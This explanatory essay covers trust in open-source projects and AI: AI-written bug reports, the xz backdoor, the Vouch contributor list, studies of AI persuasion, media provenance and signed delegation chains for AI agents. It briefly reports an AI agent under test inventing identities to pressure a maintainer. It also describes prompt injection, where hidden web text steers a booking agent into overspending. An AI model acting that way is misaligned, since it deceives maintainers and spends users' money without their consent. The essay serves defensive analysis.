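Published figures on this problem are scarce. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, once received seven security reports within 16 hours. Its maintainers stopped paying rewards for such reports because so many were worthless and written by AI. The figure doesn't show how many reports arrive in a normal week, or how many of the seven were wrong. But the decision makes sense, because cash rewards attract careless senders when reports take almost no effort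 to write. Sequoia's developers have the same problem with AI-written reports.

In *The synthetic senior*, a talk at the FOSDEM 2026 conference, the speaker said that maintainers were burning out trying to mentor everyone who sent a pull request, and that some projects had begun closing pull requests. The speaker worried that turning contributors away would also lose the newcomers they would have gone on to mentor. In the talk's idealised calculation, mentoring reaches about 59,000 people within five years, though the speaker admitted that "it's never that clean".

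Many contributors also don't stay long. As Duck Alignment Academy's *Trust in open source communities* points out, they may fix one bug and move on, so a project can't rely on a long relationship to decide whether to trust them. If an AI wrote the patch, the maintainer has to wonder whether the sender understands it well enough to answer questions.

Even a maintainer who knows the sender of a patch may not know how it was written. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes a kernel patch that Sasha Levin generated with a language model. The maintainer who had accepted it was surprised to learn this. Another developer then proposed a "Generated-by" label for such patches. The label would help maintainers decide how closely to read patches from honest senders, but a careless sender could leave it off.

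### The xz backdoor

Requiring effort from newcomers keeps out people who don't care much about the result, but it does little against an attacker who is willing to do years of good work. It failed to stop such an attacker at XZ Utils, a small data-compression tool that is part of many Linux systems and was maintained by one unpaid volunteer.

*XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) dates the first known open-source contribution from the account JiaT75 to 2021. According to Voss's *Trust Does Not Travel*, the account's owner, who went by Jia Tan, began sending good, polite patches to XZ Utils late that year. In 2022, strangers on the project's mailing list complained that maintenance was too slow. The maintainer was exhausted and had a competent helper, so he began to share control, and by 2023 Jia Tan was a maintainer too.

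In February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a hidden backdoor. The backdoor altered sshd, which lets administrators log in to a computer remotely. Anyone with a particular secret key could hide code in a login certificate and run it on an affected machine. Some Linux distributions had already shipped the new version when a database engineer noticed that his logins were taking half a second longer than usual. He investigated, and the backdoor became public on 29 March. According to Schneier, nobody had seen an attacker use it, so its purpose remains unknown.

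The complaints mattered as much as the patches because they made handing over control look like a service to users. Whoever sent the patches may also have invented the people who complained. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an AI agent under test had used invented identities to pressure a real maintainer, so this tactic may no longer require a patient human.

Checking signatures would not have stopped the attack, because Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer publishing an official release, and the signature would have been valid. SybilRank and similar methods would probably have failed too, because the account had a real working relationship with another maintainer. Having newcomers start with small contributions didn't help either, because the attacker did them well.

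Personhood credentials could have prevented one person from posing as several unhappy users. But the decision wasn't put to a vote, and three colleagues with one credential each could have written the same complaints. Having to meet the maintainer in person would have been a serious obstacle for a lone criminal but a much smaller one for a state, which is the most likely culprit.

A second reviewer with the power to block a release would have had the best chance of catching the backdoor. The attacker added unexplained test files and described some changes misleadingly, which a careful reader could have noticed. With one exhausted reviewer, the project had hardly any code review, which weakens Voss's claim that nobody found a hole in it. The project couldn't simply have required two people to approve each release, because the maintainer had no second person, which was why he had accepted Jia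 Tan's help.

### Vouch

Some developers have suggested charging a dollar to open a pull request and refunding it if the patch is good. This would restore a cost that AI can't remove. But a project that keeps the unrefunded dollars would make money by rejecting good patches, and some volunteers say they would never pay to work for free. A dollar is also a bigger obstacle for a student in a poor country than for a professional in a rich one.

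Hashimoto's alternative, Vouch, uses a list of people. He released it in February 2026. Each project keeps a plain text file, which might contain these lines:

```
github:deniz
-github:emre sent code he could not explain
```

The first line vouches for Deniz's GitHub account. The minus sign in the second means the project has denounced Emre's account, and the rest of the line gives an optional reason. An account that isn't on the list counts as unknown.

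When somebody opens a pull request, Vouch looks up the account. If nobody has vouched for it, the software can close the request before a maintainer spends any time on it. A project can also choose a milder rule that admits unknown accounts and blocks only denounced ones. Registered bots and people who already have permission to change the code pass automatically.

To vouch for a newcomer, a maintainer writes "vouch" under the newcomer's post, and the software adds a line to the file. Writing "denounce" adds a line with a minus sign. In mitchellh's first version, only people who could change the project's code could do this. The later version also accepts people whose role is limited to sorting incoming reports. By default, a newcomer on the list can't vouch for others, but mitchellh has since added an option for a second list of people who may vouch. As in GnuPG, a project can accept someone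 without making them an introducer.

Projects form a web of trust by sharing these lists. A project can read other projects' lists and admit people they have vouched for, or turn away people they have denounced. Hashimoto suggests that a project can automatically trust someone who has proved trustworthy in another.

This sharing saves work but also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose a project accepts anyone who appears on any of ten other projects' lists, and there is a 1% chance that each of those projects has vouched for a particular attacker. If they decide independently, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. An honest contributor faces the same risk of being blocked if each project has a 1% chance of denouncing her unfairly and one denunciation is enough to block her. Requiring two of the ten projects to agree would reduce either risk to about 0.4%, but would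 also shut out newcomers whom only one project knows.

In chwtutha's discussion thread *Vouch*, the participant alexjurkiewicz argued that a web of trust is only as trustworthy as its laxest member. He added that nobody is particularly keen to vet new users and that people rarely update their judgements, and he blamed the same problems for the failure of PGP's web of trust.

### Who uses it

Hashimoto calls Vouch experimental and names only Ghostty as a user in his instructions. Its GitHub page had 3,024 stars eleven days after he created it, but a star is only a bookmark, so this measures interest rather than use. A member of Plone, a project that makes software for managing websites, recommended Vouch in *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*, but that doesn't show that Plone adopted it. A developer who collected Vouch lists from across GitHub in February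 wrote that there was "so little adoption" that he had used only the most basic scoring method.

There seem to be no published figures on how many bad contributions Vouch has kept out, how much time it has saved, or how many good newcomers it has discouraged. A before-and-after count from Ghostty would be a start, but it would be hard to interpret because GitHub has been changing too. In the discussion chwtutha started, another participant announced that maintainers would soon be able to configure pull request access on GitHub itself.

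Hashimoto has also said Ghostty will leave GitHub. The list is a text file that works with any hosting website, but the ready-made tools that check newcomers are for GitHub, so Ghostty will need others.

### Objections to Vouch

Newcomers are in an awkward position if they need a vouch to contribute but must contribute to earn one. *Private open source* (2026) also predicts that vouching will make communities more alike, because they will be less welcoming to people who turn up unannounced. Hashimoto replies that getting a vouch needn't be difficult. For his own projects, people only have to introduce themselves and describe how they would like to contribute.

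That answers much of the objection, as long as newcomers have a way to introduce themselves, normally by opening an issue (a thread for reporting a bug or starting a discussion). But the later version of Vouch can also close issues from unknown accounts, so a project that turns this on needs to give newcomers another way to introduce themselves.

An AI can pass this test by writing a friendly introduction, so a vouch from one of Hashimoto's projects is weak evidence of the newcomer's skill or honesty. The vouch mainly gives the project something to withdraw if the newcomer behaves badly. He can then open another account and introduce himself again, a familiar problem wherever pseudonyms are easy to create. The test may still discourage people who send the same careless patch to hundreds of projects, since they would have to introduce themselves to each one first.

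Denouncing people is harder to defend. A person can end up on a list for one bad patch or a heated argument, and Vouch has no built-in appeal. Hashimoto leaves such matters to each project, and Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, quotes him as saying, "I'm not the value police for the world." This is a reasonable answer for a single project, whose maintainers can remove an entry if they change their minds. It is weaker when other projects import the list, because they may block someone they have never dealt with. The newcomer would then have to find out which list blocked her and persuade people she may never have meant to work with to remove her.

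The file also gives an importing project little information about each vouch. It can hold a reason, but it has no standard place for the date or the name of the person who vouched. A maintainer can usually find these in the file's change history, though that takes work. These details matter when someone who was vouched for proves untrustworthy. After banning a member, some invitation-only communities review everyone that member invited and suspend the inviting rights of whoever let the member in. A project that wanted to do this with imported vouches would need to know who made them.

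Sharing lists also takes vouches out of context. A project that edits documentation might vouch for anyone who writes clearly, while one that handles passwords might want months of good work first. Both add the same kind of line to the file. The second project shouldn't import the first one's list unless it treats a vouch only as permission to send a patch.

Vouchbook, which rosslazer presented in *Show HN*, turns the lists into scores. It collects Vouch files from across GitHub and gives more weight to vouches from projects with many stars. Its developer planned to let projects use these scores to approve contributors automatically. A commenter objected that someone could create several projects to vouch for himself, then inflate their stars. The commenter also pointed out that a small contribution to a famous project could earn a higher score than a larger one to an obscure project, which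 would draw help away from the projects that need it most.

The commenter suggested ranking people with a method like PageRank and rewarding vouches from many different projects. Rosslazer liked the idea. But Cheng and Friedman's proof applies here too, so each project would have to start the ranking from a few others it trusts.

*Private open source* raises the concern that vouching could make another xz-style attack easier, because one member's vouch may lower everyone else's guard. According to It's FOSS, Hashimoto's answer is that an attacker can't get code accepted through persuasion alone, since a reviewer still has to approve it. He is right that a vouch doesn't give anyone the power to change the code. But reviewers may read a familiar contributor's work less closely, and Jia Tan, the xz attacker, eventually became one of the people approving code. Vouch controls who may contribute,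 so a project needs a separate rule for who may approve changes.

### Handing over authority

A handover can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Voss describes how in 2006 a developer packaging software for Debian asked the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, whether he could remove two lines that were triggering warnings in a debugging tool. He got an ambiguous answer and removed them. For the next 20 months, keys generated with Debian's version came from only 32,768 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Each side assumed the other was checking. Voss concludes that at every handover, somebody has to examine what they receive and take responsibility for it.

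The Linux kernel now has a written rule about who must act if it loses its central maintainer. According to the kernel documentation's *Linux kernel project continuity*, more than 100 maintainers look after their own parts of the kernel, but their changes all go into one main repository, which Linus Torvalds normally manages. Others can manage it too, and did for version 4.19 in 2018. The rule applies if those in charge of the repository can't or won't continue and don't arrange a transition themselves.

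It grew out of a discussion at the Maintainers Summit, a meeting of senior kernel developers, in December 2025, according to PC Gamer's *The Linux kernel now has a succession plan*. In the patch he sent in January, Williams (2026), in *Documentation*, called it "a plan for a plan". It works as follows:

1. The organiser of the latest Maintainers Summit takes charge of the process. The chair of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board is the backup.
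2. Within 72 hours, the organiser opens a discussion with the people invited to that summit and calls a meeting between them and the board.
3. If there has been no summit for 15 months, the board chooses whom to invite.
4. The group decides how to manage the repository and has two weeks to tell the wider community what will happen.

The details of the first three steps come from Particle.news' *Linux Kernel Formalizes Continuity Plan for Post-Torvalds Scenarios*, and the two-week limit comes from It's FOSS's *What Happens to Linux After Linus Torvalds?*. The It's FOSS article also reports that Torvalds signed the change that made the plan official, and that many people expect Greg Kroah-Hartman to take over. But the plan leaves the choice to the group, so the project isn't committed to someone who may have left or lost people's confidence by the time it needs a successor.

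The plan makes it much harder than it was at xz for a patient stranger to gain control by exploiting one tired person. Such a stranger would have to earn an invitation to the summit and then win over a group of developers who have worked together for years. Strangers complaining on a mailing list would have no say. The kernel's web of keys would also help members check that an announcement came from a developer they know. Nobody has yet had to use the plan, and 72 hours isn't long to organise volunteers in many countries who have just lost a colleague.

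The maintainer of a project like XZ Utils, which has no summit or advisory board, could still ask two or three developers from other projects to approve anyone new before that person can publish releases. These developers might be easier to find than a second maintainer because they wouldn't have to do the daily work. The maintainer would be just as tired, but an attacker would have to persuade people who weren't desperate for help.

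## When a trusted person's judgement is influenced by AI

Outside reviewers help a project only if their judgement is sound. Suppose Deniz vouches that Emre is an honest seller. She is the real Deniz, nobody has copied her key, and she believes what she signed. But she is wrong about Emre, and AI contributed to her mistake. Checking Deniz's voice, key or personhood would not reveal the mistake to Ana, because each check would correctly show that the vouch comes from Deniz.

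An AI writing on Emre's behalf may have persuaded her. Or she may have relied on her own assistant to assess him or write the vouch, without anyone trying to persuade her. If Ben and Carla use the same assistant as she does, their agreement with her may add little evidence.

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with someone arguing for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

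The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours on research.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
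| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and answered almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims, since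 the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

The participants in this test were talking to strangers about public policy and risked little by changing their minds, whereas Deniz knows Emre and her reputation is at stake. These differences could help or hurt her. A warning from Ben might outweigh anything an unknown AI could write, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. But if Emre lets an AI write his messages, the AI benefits from her trust in him.

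In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

So most of the change in opinion fades within months, at least after a single conversation. But a vouch that Deniz signs the same evening stays in force, and she may never think to withdraw it. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, though these experiments didn't test that.

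### Relying on an assistant's opinion

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether people notice when an assistant gives them bad advice. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth measured how much participants trusted it by then.

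When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, but the difference was not reliable. They tended to trust the AI from the start and to lose that trust only when they saw it fail. Deniz rarely gets such feedback. If Emre cheats a buyer next spring, she won't find out unless somebody tells her.

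An introducer should often say "I don't know him well enough", and AI seems to make people less willing to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped giving that answer. They answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, and their confidence was about two and a half times as high. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this. The confidence may also last. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was removed.

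### Letting an assistant write the vouch

Deniz may have formed her own opinion of Emre and asked the assistant only to put it into words. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political questions, then edit AI-written versions until these reflected their views. Participants edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

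Readers who didn't know which version they were reading thought the writers sounded more confident and more educated in the AI version. Writers who had originally sounded among the least confident gained 18 points on a 100-point scale of apparent confidence, while those who had sounded among the most confident gained fewer than three. If the same thing happens to references, a hesitant vouch will read much like a confident one, and Ana won't see the hesitation that would have warned her.

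Deniz could agree with every sentence of the draft and still sign something misleading. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who wrote with an opinionated assistant. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose those ideas from the ones it offered. Deniz's assistant might mention the years in which Emre paid on time and never ask about the three translations he still owes her for.

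Ana can't correct for this by reading more closely. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), letters from eleven AI models averaged 0.996 on a standard measure of positive tone, where the maximum is 1. If Ana's assistant grades the letters, it may favor those written by certain models, as the title suggests. Signs of effort have also become less reliable, as maintainers found with patches. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines a job platform where a score that had reflected workers' effort averaged 5.16 before language models arrived and 11.88 in proposals written with the platform's own AI tool.

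### When members share an assistant

Suppose Ben and Carla each ask the assistant Deniz used whether Emre seems reliable. If the assistant misreads Emre's record, all three can make the same mistake within an hour. Neither GnuPG's rule nor Sequoia's would discount their vouches, just as neither would if a forged passport had fooled several signers. A misleading newspaper article that all three had read would cause the same problem, but Ana could find the article more easily than three private conversations with an assistant.

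Choosing assistants from different companies may help less than it seems to. Röttger and colleagues tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and on nearly every measure all three changed readers' impressions in the same direction. The result concerns how people come across in writing, so it doesn't show that the models would make the same mistake about Emre. That depends on the information each has about him.

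A shared assistant also gives its supplier influence over the whole group. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for. A supplier with a stake in Emre's business wouldn't have to forge a vouch if it could make every member's assistant slightly more favourable to him.

### Could people lose shared standards of evidence?

Some writers fear a much wider failure they call epistemic collapse. They imagine AI compressing a century of discoveries into a decade and overturning basic beliefs faster than people can adjust. Fact-checking would stop working because people would no longer agree on what counts as evidence. Nobody would have time to build a track record, and many people would choose whichever AI comforted them.

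Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) is more hopeful. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes using AI to make honesty easier to check. Three of its proposals could help Ana:

- Notes attached to claims would extend a system used on the social network X, where a correction appears once readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought estimates that an AI could assess a post for one to ten cents.
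- A reliability record would collect a person's past claims, predictions and promises, compare them with sources and later events, and rate the person separately on each topic.
- Provenance tracing would follow a claim back to the original evidence. It might show Ana that three people's praise of Emre all goes back to one letter.

The experiment by Jones and colleagues weakens the pessimists' point about track records. Participants learned to distrust a bad assistant after four conversations, so a track record needn't take years to build if results come quickly, though results are often slow to appear in loans, careers and software security. The claim that people will choose comfort has more support, since Röttger's participants preferred AI text even though they objected to some of the ways it changed how they came across.

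The claim about shared evidence is harder to test. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in September 2026 that crowdsourced notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Coverage could be this poor even if everyone agreed about evidence. The collapse argument also depends on discoveries coming faster than anyone has yet experienced. The present evidence supports a narrower worry, that people keep trusting bad sources when nothing shows them their mistakes.

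Forethought's proposals also have gaps. It says early prototypes of reliability records exist, but gives no measurements of whether they make anyone more honest. It also expects trouble getting people to use such tools, and unreliable people would have a reason to discredit the ratings. Small samples are another problem in a web of trust. Deniz may have vouched for ten people who all proved honest, but an introducer who is wrong 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of the same record.

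### Assistants that screen messages

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and the computer engineer Wei Dai have debated whether a person's own AI could protect them from manipulation. Christiano imagined automated systems reading most messages before he did and telling him what effect each was likely to have. He argued that an attacker has to predict that a message will mislead him, and that an equally capable defender can make the same prediction. Senders might also put down deposits or face legal liability, so they would lose something if an attack failed.

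Dai asked how the filter would distinguish a long manipulative conversation from an honest one about, say, morality. The filter might learn what Dai would normally say and flag anything else as a sign of manipulation. But then he couldn't change his mind without looking suspicious. His own AI might warn him that an unusual opinion would get him blocked, and people's ideas would come to depend on what the filters let through.

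Christiano replied that a defender should examine how a message affects its reader instead of guessing whether its sender has changed. If someone's remarks keep producing errors in the same direction, the filter can detect the pattern. He conceded that this is harder when the right answer depends on things only other people know. He thought the problem wasn't especially hard in principle, but might still be too hard for civilisation.

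Christiano's argument works better for vouches than for moral questions, because Deniz's assistant can check whether Emre delivered the last five vans. The assistant still needs to be loyal to her and about as capable as the attacker's AI. The argument fails if the attacker can afford a better model or if the assistant's supplier favours him.

Dai's worry applies to vouches too. Suppose Ben, who has always praised Emre, suddenly writes that Emre cheated him. A filter that looks for unusual behaviour might hide the message Deniz most needs. An assistant that left the message visible and added a comment would avoid this, but it would let more manipulation through.

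### What signed provenance shows

Emre might also send Deniz a photograph of the van. An industry coalition called C2PA has developed Content Credentials, a standard for recording where an image came from. The camera or editing program records what made the image and how it has changed, then signs this record together with a digest of the image. If the signature and digest both check out, Deniz knows that whoever held the signing key made those statements and that nobody has since altered the protected parts of the file.

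She doesn't know whether the van is Emre's or whether he has turned back its mileage counter. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is true. Microsoft co-founded the coalition, and its report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

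Even the narrower guarantee has weaknesses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) found that approved checking programs don't have to look for revoked certificates. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after someone used the camera to sign an AI image. Months later, one approved program still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. The researchers could also replace timestamps without detection and change the location recorded in a photograph from a Google phone. An image from an Arizona government trial passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

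Platforms often remove credentials from content when it is published. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted a signed AI video on eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. That month Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 AI posts across five platforms. Its March 2026 audit found some improvement. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, but Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Platforms also recognise some companies' credentials but not others'. Pinterest, for example, recognised OpenAI's but not Google's, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

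Deniz can therefore infer very little from a missing credential. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that its absence would be suspicious only if nearly all content, including genuine photographs, carried credentials.

Text is harder still. Young and colleagues explain that Content Credentials work only for text in formats such as PDF, and that watermarks (hidden patterns in the wording) are unreliable in short passages and can be removed by paraphrasing. Deniz can sign plain text with her PGP key, but the signature would be equally valid on words her assistant wrote.

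### What a group can do

Feedback is the remedy with the best experimental support. A group could tell introducers how the people they vouched for turned out, so that they learn when their own judgement, or their AI assistant's, was wrong. Jones and colleagues showed that feedback works for quiz questions, but nobody seems to have tested it on vouching.

Members can write the vouch themselves before they open an assistant. In Röttger's study, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the AI started from only a numerical rating, and 4.8 when it rewrote the person's own full paragraph. Warning writers that AI might make them sound more extreme didn't lead them to edit more, and instructing the AI to preserve their stance didn't reliably help.

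Limiting the length and pace of an applicant's case should reduce AI's advantage, as it did in Hackenburg's experiment. But even the restricted AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, so someone still has to check the applicant's claims. A group could also make vouches expire after a year unless the introducer confirms them. This makes sense because AI's effect fades, although no one has measured whether introducers would reconsider or just click "confirm". A one-week wait before signing is easier to arrange, but the follow-up came too late to show how much of the effect fades in a week.

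Other precautions take little effort but are untested. Members can record their opinions before seeing anyone else's, and say which AI assistant they used. They can also limit a vouch to what they have seen for themselves. Ana would learn more from "He paid me on time for years and now owes me for three jobs" than from a page of praise, and she could phone Deniz to ask whether the debt has since been paid.

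## Identity and delegated authority for AI agents

Ana can phone Deniz about a vouch, but her assistant will often deal with other people's assistants while she is busy. Suppose Ben is renting a cottage for a weekend with friends, and his assistant is asking who will commit to paying a share. A program that claims to act for Ana replies and agrees to pay $180. If Ana never authorised this, Ben will have to pay for a room nobody wants. His assistant therefore needs to know which agent sent the message, whom it acts for, what it may do, and how to stop it.

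Inside one company, a central system can answer these questions. Agents that belong to different people may not share an identity provider, permission rules or audit records (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*). *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that give AI models access to tools through the Model Context Protocol standard. None of the servers verified who was calling. The standard has since added an optional check. In A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, each agent presents a card describing itself, and nobody has to confirm the description.

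### One delegation, step by step

Ana told her assistant to arrange her weekend, and the assistant passed the job to a booking agent, a specialised program that another company runs. A design like Prakash's would record this as a chain of signed grants:

1. Ana signs a grant to her assistant's public key. It lists the permitted actions, a spending limit, an expiry time and how many times the assistant may pass authority on.
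2. The assistant adds a grant to the booking agent's key, with tighter limits and a note of what the task is for, and signs it.
3. The booking agent sends Ben's assistant its request with both grants attached. It signs the request to show that it holds the key named in the second grant.

A sub-agent that exists for only one task doesn't need a registered name, because its public key can serve as its identifier.

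| | Ana's grant to her assistant | The assistant's grant to the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read her calendar, agree dates, commit money | Agree dates, commit money |
| Spending limit | $300 | $200 |
| May deal with | Anyone in the group | Ben's assistant |
| Expires | Sunday | 6 p.m. today |
| Further steps allowed | 1 | 0 |

Every permission in the second grant (S₂) must also be in the first (S₁), or S₂ ⊆ S₁. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) applies this rule at every step of a delegation chain. Ana's assistant can't evade this rule by claiming more authority than it has, because Ben's assistant also receives the grant Ana signed. The last row uses a limit from *Overlaying Governance* (2026), where 0 means an agent may not delegate further.

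Ben's assistant checks the chain of grants backwards from the booking agent. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a procedure in which the receiver checks each grant's signature, compares its limits with those of the grant before it, and looks for a revocation. The chain in *AgentCap* ends at a key belonging to the software that sets an organisation's permissions, whereas this one ends at Ana's key. Ben's assistant recognises her key because Ana and Ben exchanged keys in person. If it didn't recognise the key, the chain would show only that somebody calling herself Ana had authorised the booking.

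### What narrowing misses

Some designs lose restrictions as agents delegate authority. *NostrAgent* (2026) compares each grant only with the one before it, and treats an empty list of actions or resources as unrestricted. If an agent in the middle of a chain leaves a list empty, the limits Ana set in that list no longer apply to later agents. A receiver can avoid this by accepting only permissions that appear in every grant. *InterSAGE* (2026) narrows permissions similarly, by keeping only the overlap at each step.

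Correctly narrowing each agent's authority doesn't limit what the agents can spend in total. Ana's assistant could hire two booking agents and allow each of them $200, letting them spend $400 together when her budget is $300. Someone has to keep a running count of the spending. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents, which records past actions and budgets so that it can refuse prohibited combinations.

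Instructions can also get lost. Suppose Ana said she would come only if the cottage allowed dogs, but her assistant left this out when it passed on a summary of the task. Ana could end up with a room she can't use even though every signature is valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this loss of context and calls the designs for longer chains of delegation early proposals. It is still unclear how to state a task precisely enough for software to enforce and clearly enough for users to understand.

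A valid grant also doesn't protect an agent from being tricked. The cottage's web page might contain hidden text telling the booking agent to commit Ana to the most expensive room. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses this as the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider gets an agent to misuse authority it really has. Prakash reports that his software rejected all 600 attacks in his own tests. This is evidence that the software enforces its rules, but a tricked agent that stays within its limits doesn't break any. Narrow limits do cap the loss, here at $200.

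### When the receiver relies on a cached check

Suppose Ben's assistant checks the chain at 3 p.m. and finds it valid. At 3.10 Ana notices that the booking agent is following instructions from an advertisement, and she revokes her assistant's grant, which should also cancel the booking agent's. At 3.12 the booking agent commits her to paying $180. If Ben's assistant relies on its check from 3 p.m., it will accept that commitment.

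Checking the signatures again wouldn't help, because they are still correct and the grant doesn't expire until 6 p.m. Help Net Security's *ZeroID* describes this weakness in an open-source identity system for agents. Revoking a token (a signed permission) in ZeroID immediately cancels every token derived from it. But if contacting the server for every request is too slow, a service can check signatures locally with stored public keys, and this local check doesn't look for revocations. In the example, the booking agent could keep using its grant for 2 hours and 50 minutes after Ana cancelled it.

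*AgentCap* avoids this by never relying on an earlier result. Ben's assistant could instead limit the delay to ten minutes by refreshing its list of revocations that often. Ana's assistant could also issue grants that last only five minutes, but it would need 48 of them to cover four hours. A reasonable compromise is to allow a cached check for a question about dates and require a fresh one before committing money. If the revocation service is down, Ben's assistant should then refuse to commit money and wait. Revoking a grant doesn't undo a payment that has already gone through.

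Cancelling everything below a revoked grant can also remove access that someone else still needs. Ben might be using the same booking agent for his own trip. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that keeps a shared agent's access as long as one independent chain still authorises it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers what happens when an agent's security state changes before any grant is revoked. If Ana's assistant starts behaving strangely, for example, the rules have to specify whether the agents it has hired should lose some authority in the meantime.

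### Where the root of trust lies

Every chain has to end at a root of trust, which is something the receiver already trusts. For Ana and Ben, this is a key they exchanged themselves. When the parties are strangers, the main designs use domain names, credential issuers, or an organisation's own server.

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed a directory of agents, and *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) revised the design. An agent's operator proves to a registration authority that it controls a domain name. The authority issues a certificate for a name that combines the domain with the software's version number, and records the registration in a public log that nobody can rewrite. A companion project, DNS-AID, helps agents find one another through the domain name system (Help Net Security, *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS*,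 2026).

Courtney and colleagues give the example of a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier and can't distinguish the supplier's agent from one at a look-alike domain. But an impostor who owns the look-alike domain could also register with ANS, because they can prove they control it. The payer can detect the impostor only if the supplier has also provided an optional identifier for the organisation itself and the payer knows which identifier to expect. Ana probably has no domain, so the company that provides her assistant would register it under the company's own. Ben's assistant could then identify the company running her assistant, but would still need Ana's signed grant to verify that it acts for her.

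In KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), a framework from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, agents have decentralised identifiers, like those proposed for kernel developers. They carry their grants of authority as signed credentials, which organisations can check without arranging anything in advance. The receiver still has to trust whoever issued the credential, and Prakash points out that an identifier that proves only its own key gives nobody a reason to do so. A web of trust could supply that reason, since Ben already knows Ana.

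The third design works inside an organisation. An agent sends its token to the organisation's server and gets back a narrower one for a sub-agent. Prakash objects that this exchange leaves no record of the original chain of delegation, but ZeroID's tokens name the sub-agent, the agent that delegated to it and the person who authorised the work. His stronger objection is that each organisation needs its own server and can't check another's tokens without a prior arrangement. Ana and Ben are unlikely to have one.

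| Design | Root of trust | Can strangers use it without a prior arrangement? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | Domain names and a registration authority | Yes, to identify the agent's operator | Specification published, early support in directories |
| KYA-OS | The issuer of the credential | Yes, if the receiver trusts the issuer | Specification in development, with prototypes and demonstrations |
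| Token exchange | The organisation's own server | No | Software and commercial services available |

ANS has been publicised more than it has been used. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans to launch ANS and said systems would be able to verify an agent's permissions. According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, ANS covers only who the agent is, and the receiving system decides what the agent may do. The project launched on 10 November with seven specification documents and the support of eleven organisations. The Linux Foundation cites two examples of early use: a directory that can check ANS identities and a search tool that passes another standard's tests. These show that other software can work with ANS, but not how many agents have registered or whether ANS has prevented any fraud.

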